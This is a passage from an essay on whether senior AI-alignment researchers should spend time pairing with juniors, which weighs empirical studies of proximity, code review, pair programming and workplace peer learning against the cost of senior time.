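While the offices were open, experienced engineers on co-located teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the firm's main codebase than experienced engineers on two-building teams. That is a large difference, since the average engineer wrote 1.8. Newer engineers wrote about as many programs on either kind of team.

The gap disappeared when the offices closed. Experienced engineers who had lost their nearby teammates gained 0.58 programs a month relative to the others. This is probably the better estimate of how much proximity had reduced their output, because it compares the same engineers before and after the closures, while the 0.76 may partly reflect differences in who was on which team.

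Newer engineers on co-located teams also gained 0.30 programs a month. Emanuel and colleagues attribute this to the skills these engineers had picked up, but it might also mean that receiving help takes time. Given the margins of error, the difference between 0.58 and 0.30 could easily be chance, so the closures alone are not firm evidence that the help reduced experienced engineers' output more than newer engineers' output.

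The return to the office gives some further evidence that seniors produce less when they help juniors. Under the three-day rule, engineers on co-located teams wrote 0.91 fewer programs a month across all the firm's codebases, a fall of 11.7%. Engineers aged 29 and over wrote 1.4 fewer, while younger ones showed no clear change. Emanuel and colleagues also split the engineers by time at the firm, but their estimates comparing the three-day period with earlier ones are too imprecise to show which group lost output. When they presented the findings at the firm, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

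Mentoring may not account for all of the lost output. Proximity added about 27 words of written comments per program, and engineers wrote fewer than two programs a month for the main codebase. Even if experienced engineers wrote most of those comments, that comes to less than a hundred extra words a month each. They may also have read the code more closely, but that seems unlikely to have taken as long as writing half a program. Much of the remaining time presumably went to conversation, which isn't in the firm's records. Some of that would have been help at a colleague's desk, and some interruptions and chat.

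The result is difficult to apply to pairing because the study measured only sitting near teammates and reviewing finished code. A senior who pairs for an hour each working day gives up about an eighth of a 40-hour week, which happens to be close to the 11.7% fall in output. But a scheduled session might reduce the senior's output less than an open-plan office does if the junior saves up questions for it, or more if it breaks up a morning the senior needed for concentrated work.

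The "experienced" engineers were also not very senior. The cutoff was 16 months at the firm, and the engineers' average age was 29. Many of those above the cutoff would probably count as juniors on a research team, so an hour of a senior alignment researcher's time is probably harder to replace than an hour of theirs.

The count of programs also doesn't measure how much the missing ones were worth. Losing 0.58 programs a month mattered little if the experienced engineers dropped their least useful changes first, but a lot if they lost the long quiet stretches in which they did their hardest work. This uncertainty is probably greater in research, where one good choice of project can matter more than months of competent experiments. Estimating *p* from the lost programs would require knowing how many junior hours it would take to replace them.

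### Who gets the benefit

The firm lost some of the engineers it had trained. During the closures, 1.2% of engineers from co-located teams left each month for what they said was a better job, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from two-building teams. By the end of the closures, almost a quarter of the co-located group had left, compared with a sixth of the other group. The difference was concentrated among younger engineers and women, who had also received the most extra feedback from sitting near their teammates.

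Total compensation was similar for the two groups before and after the closures, even though one group was writing better code. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that the firm rewarded people for how they compared with their own teammates, so a team that improved together would not see its pay rise. This is another reason to distrust salary as a guide to what someone's time is worth to their employer.

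The firm gave up some of its experienced engineers' output to train juniors, and other employers got part of the benefit. This is the usual explanation for why employers underinvest in general training. When a junior alignment researcher moves to another safety team, the field still benefits, but the team whose senior spent time training them has to start again with someone else.

The firm also hired older engineers while its offices were closed. People under 29 made up less than a third of its new hires during the closures, compared with more than half before and after. A single organisation can hire experienced people when training becomes difficult, but a whole field can do so only by attracting them from outside.

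### When juniors produce more work to check

Seniors can lose time to juniors even if nobody has decided to train anyone. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft, where outside contributors propose changes and a small core of developers reviews them. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant, Copilot, which supported only some programming languages. The researchers compared 1,186 contributors who used the supported languages with 513 who used the others.

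The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits, or saved changes, after the release. Their proposed changes had to go through the core developers, who reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. The proposed changes also needed slightly more rework to meet the projects' standards.

Reviewing probably explains only part of that 19% drop. If a core developer split their time equally between reviewing and coding, 6.5% more reviewing would displace about 6.5% of their coding, unless each review also took longer. Xu and colleagues also defined core developers as the quarter who had made the most commits before Copilot's release, and people selected for an unusually busy period tend to be less busy afterwards, with or without Copilot. The researchers also could not see which developers used Copilot.

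Still, the direction is plausible, and it affects the example. The solo case includes two hours of senior review, on the assumption that the junior hands over one piece of work. A junior who can produce three versions in the same 25 hours may need six hours of review. At *p* = 4, the solo route would then take the equivalent of 49 junior hours, almost as many as pairing.

### When juniors need less help

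Seniors can regain the time they spend helping a junior if the junior later needs less help. Espinosa and Stanton (2022), in *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations*, found this at a Colombian government investigative agency. A lottery picked 63 of its 526 frontline workers for a 120-hour course in late 2018, mostly on legal analysis, writing and the specifics of their jobs. An independent unit set and scored everyone's weekly goals. It judged managers only on their own tasks, such as planning investigations, so they got no credit for helping.

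A few months after the course, the trained workers' average score had risen from 71.9% to 78.5%, while the untrained workers' score had barely changed. The trained workers also sent their managers 61.6% fewer emails, after allowing for a general decline. In a survey, frontline workers said about three quarters of their email requests to people above them were for help.

The managers' own scores rose from 70.8% to 73.0%. Those who had previously received the most email from the trained workers gained about 5.5 points, while those who had received the least gained almost nothing. However, the lottery did not assign managers, and some of the busiest may have been recovering from an unusually busy spring. Espinosa and Stanton therefore credit the course with only about one point of the managers' improvement. Even so, they estimate that the managers' gains made up about 45% of the course's total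 benefit, and an evaluation of the trainees alone would have missed those gains.

That share depends on how much the managers' work was worth. Managers earned about twice as much as frontline workers, and the researchers' model gives their tasks about 75% more weight. That weight can't be used as an estimate of *p* to check whether wages are a good guide, because the model assumes that the agency chose its mix of staff to keep costs down at those wages.

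The workers learned from a course rather than by sitting with a manager, so the study does not show that pairing has the same effect. But it does suggest restating the gap in the worked example as senior time to be saved later. At *p* = 4, the gap of 17 junior hours equals 4.25 senior hours, so pairing breaks even if it later saves the senior that much time on questions and reviews. At *p* = 8, the figure is about 6.1 hours. It can never exceed the eight extra senior hours that pairing took, because a senior hour saved later is worth as much as one spent now. That assumes the senior is no busier now than later, and that the junior stays long enough for the senior to get the hours back.

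## Whether pairing makes results more reliable than review does

In the worked example, with a senior hour counted as four junior hours, pairing takes the equivalent of 17 more junior hours than having the junior work alone and a senior review the result. Pairing could make up some of that difference by reducing mistakes. Arisholm and colleagues found a 48% gain in correct solutions on their complex design, but this is a poor guide to the gain over review because the consultants who worked alone had no reviewer. A review would presumably have caught some of their errors in a fraction of the time that a partner spends. The comparison should therefore count only the serious errors that pairing prevents and a review would have missed.

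### Pairs against solo programmers with a reviewer

In *Two controlled experiments concerning the comparison of pair programming to peer review*, Müller (2005) compared the two methods using 38 computer science students in Karlsruhe. Each student was to do one task in a pair and the other alone. The tasks were to find the zeros of a cubic polynomial and to solve a shuffled puzzle within a set number of moves.

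Students working alone wrote their program without running it and handed in a printout. Another student, who didn't know whose code it was, spent about an hour checking it for errors against a checklist. The author then got the comments and started testing. Pairs had no reviewer but could run their code from the beginning. Once the students thought they had finished, they had to keep fixing the program until it passed 95 out of 100 tests.

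Pairs took an average of 547 person-minutes to reach that standard, and solo programmers took 512, including the reviewer's time. The 7% difference could easily be due to chance. Müller had too little data to establish his conclusion that the two methods are interchangeable in the total time they take. He had 19 results from pairs and 23 from solo programmers, and by his own calculation only a 70% chance of detecting even a large difference. Given how much the times varied, pairs might really take anywhere from a fifth less time to a third more.

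The finished programs were about equally correct because they had to pass tests. Research seldom has tests like that, so it is more useful to compare the programs when the students first thought they were done. At that point, the pairs' programs passed 54.8% of a much larger set of tests and the reviewed programs passed 42.4%. The pairs had used 13% more person-time. Neither difference was statistically significant. Students in both groups thought they had finished when their programs still failed about half the tests.

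Müller counted everyone's minutes equally. If instead one member of each pair and every reviewer had been senior, and they had all worked at the students' pace, pairing would have taken 273 minutes of senior time per program and review 63. At *p* = 4, the total time would be equivalent to 1,367 junior minutes for pairing and 701 for review. A real senior would be faster than a student, but would have to cut the pair's time roughly in half to bring pairing's total down to review's. The two methods are interchangeable only when a senior hour is worth about the same as a junior hour.

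These pairs do resemble a senior working with a junior in one respect. Müller matched the most skilled student in each group with the least skilled, the second most skilled with the second least, and so on. Some students were almost beginners, while others had about as much experience as professional developers. He later decided that experience mattered less to a pair's productivity than he had assumed, and that he should have paired people at random.

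Swamidurai, Dennis and Kannan (2014), in *Investigating the impact of peer code review and pair programming*, compared pairing with review under test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. Review produced programs of equal quality for 28% less than pairing. Perhaps the tests had already caught much of what a partner would have noticed. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists only these two experiments comparing pairing with code review, and both used students as participants.

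### Pairs against formal inspections

A formal inspection is a heavier kind of review in which several people usually read the work in advance, then meet to go through it and record its defects. *An empirical comparison between pair development and software inspection in Thailand* (Phongpaibul and Boehm, 2006) compared inspection with pairing in a classroom and in industry. In the classroom, the pairing group used 24% less effort than the inspection group and produced better software. In industry, pairing took about 4% more effort and led to about 40% fewer major defects.

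Pairing probably saved effort in the classroom because inspections take many person-hours. Four people who each spend an hour reading and another in a meeting use eight person-hours before anyone fixes anything, whereas Müller's reviewers took about one. Some of those eight hours may add little, since Müller cites earlier research in which pairs of expert inspectors did as well as larger groups. So the 24% saving is weak evidence about how pairing compares with a single senior who reads for two hours.

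The drop in major defects is more interesting, because a formal inspection ought to be thorough and pairing still did better. But this was one experiment comparing software produced in two different ways, so the gap may partly reflect how well each team adapted to its method. Müller describes an even larger gap in a 2002 study by Tomayko, where a team using Extreme Programming had less than half the defect rate of a team following a more formal process. As he points out, the two teams' whole processes differed, so pairing may not be the reason for the difference.

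### What a partner sees and what a reviewer sees

A reviewer sees the finished code and the result, which is enough to catch many problems. In one study covered by the 2021 review of code-review research, unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. In another, between 54% and 56% of reviews missed bugs. About three quarters of the problems that programmers fix during review concern how easy the code is to maintain. The other quarter concern what the code does, and these are mostly the ones that change a research result.

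Reviewers also missed more bugs when they had a long queue of reviews and when they knew the project less well. A senior who reviews the work of ten juniors is likely to have both problems.

Some errors leave no trace in the code. In the invented case of the sabotage monitor, the monitor scored 84% on 300 transcripts and a crude length check scored 81%. Suppose the junior had tried six prompts for the monitor, each on a fresh draw of 300 transcripts, and kept the one with the highest score. If every prompt's true accuracy were 81%, the best of the six would still score about 84% by luck, so the monitor's whole advantage over the length check could come from picking the best of six. A partner would have watched the junior try all six prompts, but a reviewer would see only the chosen prompt, a correct script and one score.

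In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) gives some evidence that missing information is especially hard to notice. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where he had deleted something from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. A human reviewer who knows the field might do better, but would still have to think to ask about something that isn't there.

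A reviewer can get some of this information with little effort by asking the junior for a log of every run, including the dropped ones. The reviewer would spot the six prompts in a minute. The log would not help with the length problem, because the junior never thought of comparing the monitor with a length check and so had no run to record. A partner can suggest such comparisons while the junior is still deciding what to do.

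Because partners share the same picture of the work, they may overlook the same errors. Litvak's best single system caught 71 errors, and pooling all the systems raised the total to 93 because they missed different ones. A senior who has agreed to every step of an experiment is probably less likely than a colleague who reads it fresh to catch what their partner missed. So it seems sensible for someone outside the pair to take at least a quick look at an important result.

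Some psychologists have proposed an arrangement between review and pairing. *Open Up*, a psychology lab's mission statement, describes a "co-pilot" system, borrowed from aviation, in which at least two researchers carry out the statistical analysis. If they work separately, the second researcher has access to the data but hasn't already agreed to the first one's choices. The practice seems uncommon. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* (Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues, 2014) surveyed researchers about 697 articles they had published in six leading psychology journals. The responses, which covered about half of the articles, showed that co-authors seldom worked together on the analysis or double-checked it.

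### When a check is worth the senior's time

A check pays for itself when

senior hours × *p* < chance of a serious error × added chance of catching it × junior hours lost if it is missed

The left side is the time the check takes, measured in junior hours, and the right side is the average number of junior hours it saves. "Added" means compared with what would have happened otherwise, so an error that the junior would have found the next morning doesn't count.

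Suppose the junior's evaluation has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, and that missing it would waste 400 junior hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. Without a check, the expected loss is 80 junior hours. At *p* = 4, two hours of review are equivalent to 8 junior hours. If the review catches 25% of serious errors, it saves an expected 20 junior hours, so it is worth doing.

Ten hours of a senior researcher's pairing time are equivalent to 40 junior hours. If pairing catches 40% of serious errors, it saves 32 junior hours, so it would not be worth doing purely as a check. But the senior also helps build the evaluation, and the 17-hour gap between pairing and review already accounts for that. Pairing saves 12 more hours than review by catching more errors, which leaves 5 junior hours, or an hour and a quarter of the senior's time, for training to make up.

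At *p* = 8, the gap is 49 junior hours, and fewer errors still save 12. Training would have to make up the remaining 37 junior hours, or about 4.6 senior hours.

The answer depends heavily on how much work a missed error would waste. The table varies only that amount.

| Junior hours lost if an error is missed | Extra hours saved by pairing's higher catch rate | Left for training to repay at *p* = 4 | Left for training to repay at *p* = 8 |
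|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.2 | 15.8 | 47.8 |
| 400 | 12 | 5 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 30 | Nothing (13 hours ahead) | 19 |

Without any training benefit, pairing breaks even when a missed error would waste about 570 junior hours at *p* = 4, or more than 1,600 at *p* = 8. A junior working alone on a quick exploratory run can hardly lose that much time, but a faulty dataset that several people use for months might waste more. If the error also wastes seniors' time, each senior hour counts as *p* junior hours.

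The calculation leaves out an advantage of pairing that is small in this example. A partner can stop a mistake before the junior builds on it, while a reviewer finds it after the junior has put in 25 hours. But even if every error the review caught forced the junior to start over, the junior would lose an average of 20% × 25% × 25 hours, or 1.25 hours.

### Are these rates plausible?

The assumed error rate of 20% is not obviously too high for machine learning research. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers published at two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and in a journal, TMLR. Most of these mistakes were presumably minor, and the largest category was errors in mathematics and formulas. About 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers seem to have had at least one potentially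 substantive mistake.

These papers had already passed peer review, so a junior's unreviewed experiment might well be worse. An AI system that reads only the paper would also miss dropped runs and most bugs in the code. On the other hand, the checker may have flagged some things wrongly, and a substantive mistake in a proof or a table doesn't necessarily waste ten weeks. Given the survey, 20% looks like a reasonable guess, but the survey can't confirm that figure.

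The evidence for a review's 25% catch rate is an experiment in which a medical journal added nine major errors to each of three published trials and sent them to 607 of its reviewers. The reviewers found 2.6 errors on average, or 29%, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages between 2.58 and 3.0 for the same experiment, so the rate was at most about a third. A senior who knows the project and can ask to see the code has an advantage over a journal reviewer, but a junior's write-up often leaves out more than the full reports that the journal's reviewers read.

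The 40% catch rate for pairing is the least certain of the three numbers. None of the trials that compared pairing with review or inspection used a research experiment, so the best option is to work out what their results would imply if they applied to research.

If a review catches 25 of every 100 serious errors, 75 remain. In Müller's experiments, the pairs' programs failed about a fifth fewer tests than the reviewed programs when the students first thought they had finished. A similar reduction in errors would leave about 59, so pairing would have caught about 41. That is close to the assumed 40%, but the agreement is weak evidence because the difference in test failures was not statistically significant and a single bug can cause many test failures.

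The industrial experiment in Thailand implies a higher catch rate. If review catches 25 of every 100 serious errors and pairing leaves 40% fewer than review does, pairing leaves 45 and catches 55. The extra 30 percentage points would save 24 junior hours, more than the 17-hour gap at *p* = 4, so pairing would be worth the senior's time even if the junior learned nothing. Swamidurai and colleagues found equal quality, which implies no extra saving, so training would have to make up the full 17 hours.

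With a 20% chance of error and 400 hours at stake, pairing breaks even if it catches about 46% of errors, 21 percentage points more than review. The trials are too small and too different from research to show whether a senior and a junior would reach that rate. A research organisation could measure its own review rate without much work by planting errors in old projects and asking seniors to look for them. Pairing is harder to test because much of its value is supposed to come from preventing mistakes. To measure that, an organisation would have to give the same experiment to several pairs and to several juniors with a reviewer, then have someone else check all the results.

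## How much faster juniors become independent

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, Frederick Brooks wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". This became known as Brooks's law. Existing staff have to stop working on the project to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. McConnell (1999) reports in *Brooks' Law Repealed?* that twenty years later Brooks still thought the law was the best rough approximation to the truth. Managers often add people anyway. McConnell cites a study of British software projects in which about half of the managers whose projects had overrun by more than 30% tried to rescue them with extra staff.

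The law is about the short run, since most newcomers eventually make up for the time colleagues spend on them. Suppose a newcomer takes 40 working days to learn a project, contributes nothing until then, and takes a quarter of one colleague's time. The colleague loses ten days, so the project breaks even on day 50. If pairing took half of the colleague's time but cut the learning period to 20 days, the colleague would still lose ten days, and the project would break even on day 30.

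The same arithmetic applies to pairing in research. Daily pairing takes five times as much senior time as a weekly meeting, so it reduces the total only if the junior becomes independent in less than a fifth of the time. A junior who would need a year of weekly meetings would have to become independent in about ten weeks. A smaller speedup is enough if the junior's extra months of independent work are counted as a benefit, as they should be, or if the senior pairs only for the first few weeks.

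In a simulation by Williams, Shukla and Antón (2004), described in *An Initial Exploration of the Relationship Between Pair Programming and Brooks' Law*, teams benefited from new staff sooner when the newcomers paired than when they worked alone. Shukla (2002), in *Pair Programming and the Factors Affecting Brooks' Law*, had similarly concluded from surveys and a mathematical model that pairing reduces both the time newcomers need to understand a project and the time colleagues spend mentoring them.

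The 2004 simulation is weak evidence because its inputs came from a small convenience survey. If respondents believe that newcomers settle in faster when they pair, a simulation built on their answers will show teams recovering faster. It still helps identify what someone would need to measure, namely how long newcomers take to learn and how much of a colleague's time they use meanwhile.

### How pairing could help, and how it could backfire

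A junior who gets stuck alone has to decide whether the question is worth a senior's time and then wait for an answer. In a pairing session, the senior answers at once and can also answer questions the junior didn't know to ask. This advantage matters less for routine coding questions, many of which an AI assistant can now answer.

A senior can also stop a junior from pursuing a dead end within the first hour, instead of at the next weekly meeting. The junior sees choices that never reach a write-up, such as which surprising numbers the senior checks and which they ignore.

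Pairing can fail to make juniors independent. If the senior does most of the typing and thinking, the junior may follow every step without being able to repeat any of them. A junior may also learn to rely on the senior's reactions to spot problems instead of looking for them. And a junior who never follows a bad idea far enough to see it fail may not recognise the next one.

The best test of whether a junior has learned from a senior or only relied on them is how well the junior works after the senior leaves. Something similar happened when a group of engineers went remote. Those who had sat near their teammates still seemed to write better code than those who hadn't, which suggests that they had learned from them.

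### Two programmers at the Kennedy Space Center

*Pair Programming to Facilitate the Training of Newly-Hired Programmers* (Poff, 2003) describes a group that wrote software for testing space shuttle payloads before launch. Newcomers usually needed a year before they could work independently, but the group could seldom predict its staffing needs more than a year ahead. The group usually trained newcomers by mentoring, but senior programmers were often too busy for it, and some resented it.

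Poff asked two junior programmers to pair with each other on three user interfaces. He had estimated that one programmer of similar experience would need 124 hours. The two took 170 person-hours, 37% more, and spent about half of that time working together. They found four defects in testing, compared with the six or seven Poff had expected.

Poff also thought the pair asked him fewer questions than one junior would have, because they searched manuals and older programs together first. At *p* = 4, the 46 extra junior hours equal 11.5 senior hours. The project took about a month, so pairing would have had to save Poff about 35 minutes of mentoring a day to break even. He didn't count the questions, so nobody knows whether it did.

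This was one pair with no comparison group, and the person judging the result was also their mentor and the project's technical lead. The two had been in the group for about 18 months, so they were hardly new. They thought they had learned more about building interfaces than they would have alone, but no more about the shuttle hardware.

When the two programmers got stuck, they called in the group's interface expert, who told one of them what to do while the other took notes. The expert introduced one of the four defects, and the programmers admitted that they had checked that code less carefully than their own. This is only an anecdote, but juniors might well check less carefully too when a senior researcher is at the keyboard.

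### Sales agents who talked through their calls

The best evidence that a little expert time can have a lasting effect comes from a call centre. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (2020), Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues studied 653 agents who sold television, phone and internet packages. The firm's system assigned calls at random within each division, so revenue per call was a reasonable measure of skill.

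For four weeks in 2017, every agent had a randomly chosen partner. The researchers randomly assigned each manager, along with all their agents, to one of four groups. In the *structured meetings* group, agents filled in a worksheet about their recent calls, discussed it with their partner and wrote down one piece of advice. Those who handed in the worksheet could have a free lunch with their partner later that week. In another group, pairs competed for prizes worth about $50. A third group had both the meetings and the prizes, and the fourth had neither.

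The meetings raised revenue per call by 24% during the four weeks, and the prizes raised it by 13%. The prizes' effect disappeared once the programme ended, but agents who had held meetings stayed about 18% to 21% ahead of the comparison groups over the next 20 weeks. This suggests that the prizes made people try harder for a while and the meetings taught them something. The published version gives a more cautious figure for the average gain, more than 15%.

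The later figures are uncertain. For the group that had only meetings, the estimates for each four-week period after week eight range from about 9% to 19%, and none is statistically significant on its own. The firm's managers also believed that partners kept asking each other questions after the meetings stopped. Some of the lasting gain may therefore have come from continued help, so it isn't clear that the agents had become independent of their partners.

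Weaker agents gained more from a stronger partner than from another weaker one. Before the experiment, the weaker half of agents in the two groups with meetings made $43.31 per call and the stronger half made $69.74. Weaker agents with a stronger partner later made about $21.55 more per call, enough to close 82% of that gap. Those with another weaker agent as a partner gained $7.89, or 30% of the gap. The stronger agents' sales didn't noticeably fall.

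Helping also took little time away from the partners' own work. In an earlier draft, Sandvik and colleagues report that the average agent spent only about half of their working time on the phone, so partners could talk between calls. Few senior researchers have that much spare time during the workday.

Agents could have asked for this help at any time. Nearly all of those surveyed could name three top sellers, and they expected advice from top sellers to raise their own sales. But one said she would "never have had the courage" to approach her partner unprompted. Sandvik told Tulane's Freeman School, in *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?*, that shared spaces aren't always enough and managers have to arrange the exchange.

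That supports scheduling time with a senior, but not necessarily pairing. The agents discussed calls afterwards rather than selling together, as a junior researcher might discuss results in a weekly meeting. They had also listened in on colleagues' calls during their initial training, yet large differences in skill remained. Watching an expert evidently hadn't taught them everything they could learn from a short conversation about their own mistakes.

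### Teachers matched by their weaknesses

*Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work* (Papay, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) tested something closer to pairing in 14 Tennessee schools, half of them chosen at random for the programme. School leaders had already scored the teachers on 19 skills, such as questioning and managing behaviour. An algorithm matched teachers who had low scores in some skills with colleagues who were strong in as many of those skills as possible. Principals then asked each pair to watch each other teach, discuss how to improve and check on each other's progress during the school year.

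By the end of the year, the weaker teachers' students scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than the students of similar teachers at the other schools. That is about the difference between having a 25th-percentile teacher and a median one, and at least as large as the difference between a new teacher and one with five to ten years of experience. Only 61% of the weaker teachers took part in that role, so the effect on those who did was probably nearer 0.20. Their partners' students did no worse.

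The gains depended heavily on the match. When the partner was strong in more than about half of the teacher's weak skills, the teacher's students clearly improved. With poorer matches, the gain was about 0.04 and could have been due to chance. In classroom observations, teachers improved in the weak skills where their partner was strong and much less, if at all, in their other weak skills. The principals who did many of the observations knew about the programme, but biased scoring would explain this pattern only if they had favoured those particular skills.

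*On-the-Job Learning*, a later paper, also found that it matters who a teacher's colleagues are. White elementary school teachers became more effective at teaching Black students when they had Black colleagues. A research organisation should probably match juniors with seniors according to the skill each junior needs to learn. A senior who is excellent at choosing projects may have little to teach about checking datasets, so a junior who needs to learn to check datasets could get little from ten hours with them.

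A year later, the estimated effect had grown to 0.25 standard deviations. This figure was only marginally significant and covered 96 of the original 136 teachers. The schools also kept running the programme, and former partners could still help each other, so the estimate doesn't show how these teachers would have done without support.

Neither experiment measured how quickly people became independent. The teachers and sales agents already worked largely unsupervised, and a lack of experience didn't seem to be what held them back. Teachers with more than ten years in the job gained at least as much from the programme as newer ones. Pairing apparently taught them things that years of practice had not, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that pairing makes juniors independent sooner.

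### Do a few hours provide most of the benefit?

In the sales experiment, agents in the meetings group said they spent an average of 6.3 minutes a week on the worksheet with their partner, or 25 minutes over the four weeks. If they also talked about work for half an hour at each lunch, the total was only about 2.4 hours.

Papay and colleagues don't report how long the teachers spent together, so the table uses a guess of about 20 hours, based on an hour a week from November until the spring tests. To make the two studies comparable, the table gives both gains in standard deviations of performance among workers. The conversion for the sales agents assumes that their performance follows a bell curve.

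| | Sales agents | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's time per learner | About 2.4 hours | Perhaps 20 hours |
| Average gain | 18% to 21% more revenue per call | 0.12 standard deviations in student scores |
| Gain relative to the spread among workers | About 0.6 standard deviations | 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations |
| Gain per partner hour | 0.25 standard deviations | About 0.035 standard deviations |

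The average gains are similar. The gain per hour is about seven times as large for the sales agents, but only because of the guess about the teachers' hours. If the teachers had spent just three hours together, the two rates would be about the same. Poff's experiment can't go in the table because neither of his programmers was an expert, and he measured no gain in skill.

The sales experiment also gives some evidence on how much pairing juniors need. About half of the agents kept the same partner for all four weeks, and the others changed partners weekly. Among agents who had spent at least a week with a strong seller, changing partners made no clear difference to later sales. One week with an expert may have been enough, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from more. A proper test would vary the number of hours spent pairing, which nobody did.

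How much faster pairing makes juniors independent probably depends on how quickly they can learn the skill from an expert. Suppose each hour with an expert teaches a third of whatever the junior still has to learn from them. Two hours would then teach 56% of it and ten hours 98%, so the first two would provide more than half of the ten-hour benefit. If each hour teaches only a tenth of what remains, two hours teach 19% and ten hours 65%. The first two then provide less than a third of the ten-hour benefit, so stopping after them gives up a larger share of it.

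### Why research judgment may be slower to learn

Much of the sales advice could fit on one line of a worksheet. Partners told each other to quote the full price before mentioning a special offer, or to hold back discounts until the caller had explained what they needed. Research has similar tips, such as "Compare the monitor with a length check," which takes seconds to say and could save weeks.

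Knowing which simple check matters for a new experiment, or when to give up on a project, is hard to explain to someone else. *An Empirical Study of the Tacit Knowledge Management Potential of Pair Programming* (Wilson, 2004) tested whether pairing helps people share such knowledge. In the six-week experiment, groups of students built a web application, either by pairing and rotating partners or by dividing up the work. Quiz results suggest that the pairing groups shared more knowledge, but the quiz covered the project they had just finished, and a junior researcher needs judgment that also works on the next project.

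Sales agents could also practise sooner. They took an average of 62 calls a week, so they could try a new pitch dozens of times before the next meeting and see the revenue from each call. A junior researcher may choose only a few projects a year and get feedback much more slowly.

Both experiments also had data that identified experts. The call centre had each agent's revenue per call, and the schools had scores for 19 skills. Research organisations have publication records and reputations, which are weaker evidence of who is good at a particular kind of decision. This makes it harder to match a junior with the right partner, and the teachers' results suggest that a poor match removes most of the benefit.

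The teachers are probably the better guide to research, because managing a class takes judgment that can't be written out on a worksheet. They still improved within a school year, but nobody counted their hours. It seems reasonable to expect a junior researcher to pick up habits and checks within a few hours of pairing, and to need months of regular contact to learn the rest.

### Whether the ten paired hours pay for themselves

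In the worked example, pairing for ten hours instead of reviewing for two still has to save about 5 hours of juniors' time later if *p* = 4, or about 37 if *p* = 8.

If the junior gains as much as the sales agents did and gets 20% more done per hour, the same work takes a sixth less time. To save 5 hours at *p* = 4, the junior would have to apply the lessons to work that would otherwise take 30 hours. Saving 37 hours at *p* = 8 would require 222 hours of such work. These are about 6% and 46% of the next twelve weeks of full-time work (480 hours).

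That overstates the benefit of pairing, because the junior also learns from the alternative. The sales agents' comparison groups had no structured meetings, whereas this junior would have had 25 hours of practice and a senior's review without pairing. If those provided half of the gain, pairing would add only 10% to the junior's output. The lessons would then have to apply to 11% of the next twelve weeks' work at *p* = 4, and to 85% at *p* = 8.

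Pairing could also make up for the time it takes by reducing how much supervision the junior needs. To do so over twelve weeks, it would have to shorten each weekly one-hour meeting by about 6 minutes at *p* = 4, or by about 23 minutes at *p* = 8. Six minutes seems quite likely if the junior now checks the row order and the obvious baselines before the meeting. Twenty-three minutes is more than a third of the meeting, which is a lot to expect from ten hours of pairing.

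So pairing is probably worth the senior's time at *p* = 4, even if the junior learns little more than a few good habits. At *p* = 8, it could be worth it for a junior who is about to build several similar evaluations, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming the same for juniors in general.

A shorter pairing session looks better when senior time is that scarce. Suppose the senior pairs for only two hours, when the junior is deciding what to measure and which baselines to use, and still spends two hours on the review. If the junior's total stays at 25 hours, this takes the equivalent of 8 more junior hours than review alone at *p* = 4 and 16 more at *p* = 8, before counting any errors the session prevents or time it saves. At *p* = 8, training would have to make up at most 16 hours, compared with 37 for the full ten hours of pairing. At *p* = 4, the full ten hours may still be slightly better,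 because the senior also does part of the work.

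## How far senior time limits the growth of the field

Ten hours of pairing looked worthwhile if a senior hour was worth four junior hours, but doubtful if it was worth eight. Which figure is more accurate depends on how short the field is of senior researchers.

### What employers told MATS

MATS Research held 23 interviews in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Most were about technical work. The interviews pointed to a shortage of supervisors that funding alone doesn't fix, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations therefore tend to hire people who need very little supervision.

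The part about funding matters most, because an organisation that is short of money would turn juniors away too, but some of these organisations could apparently have paid for more. Let *p* be the number of junior hours that one senior hour is worth. A junior who works 40 hours a week and takes up two hours of a senior's time is worth having as long as *p* is below 20. If the junior takes up five hours, *p* has to be below 8. So an organisation that turns away a junior it could afford is acting as if *p* were quite high or the junior would need a lot of help, though it may just be afraid of a bad hire.

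MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study", and doesn't report how many interviewees named supervision as their main limit. One person conducted all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS, a charity that runs mentored fellowships, also chose the organisations and has some incentive to believe that the field lacks mentoring. Team leads know whether they have time to supervise another person, but they are less well placed to say what limits the field as a whole.

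Some larger organisations in the study had room to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring, so more time from senior researchers would not have helped.

Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs training programmes for the field, argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage was of generalists, people who can start and run projects, rather than researchers. Kairos has since raised $50 million, partly to train and support such people, so it has a stake in its diagnosis, just as MATS does. Kairos and MATS could both be right, since a research team can lack supervisors while the field lacks people to found new teams.

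### Fellowships keep finding mentors

MATS has not struggled to recruit mentors, which suggests that senior researchers still have some time for more people. Its first full-scale cohort had 7 mentors, according to its *Summer 2022* page, and its *Summer 2026* page announced 100. The table gives figures for some of the cohorts in between, taken from the pages for *Winter 2023* and *Summer 2025*, a retrospective by MATS (2024) and an alumni profile, *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*.

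| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
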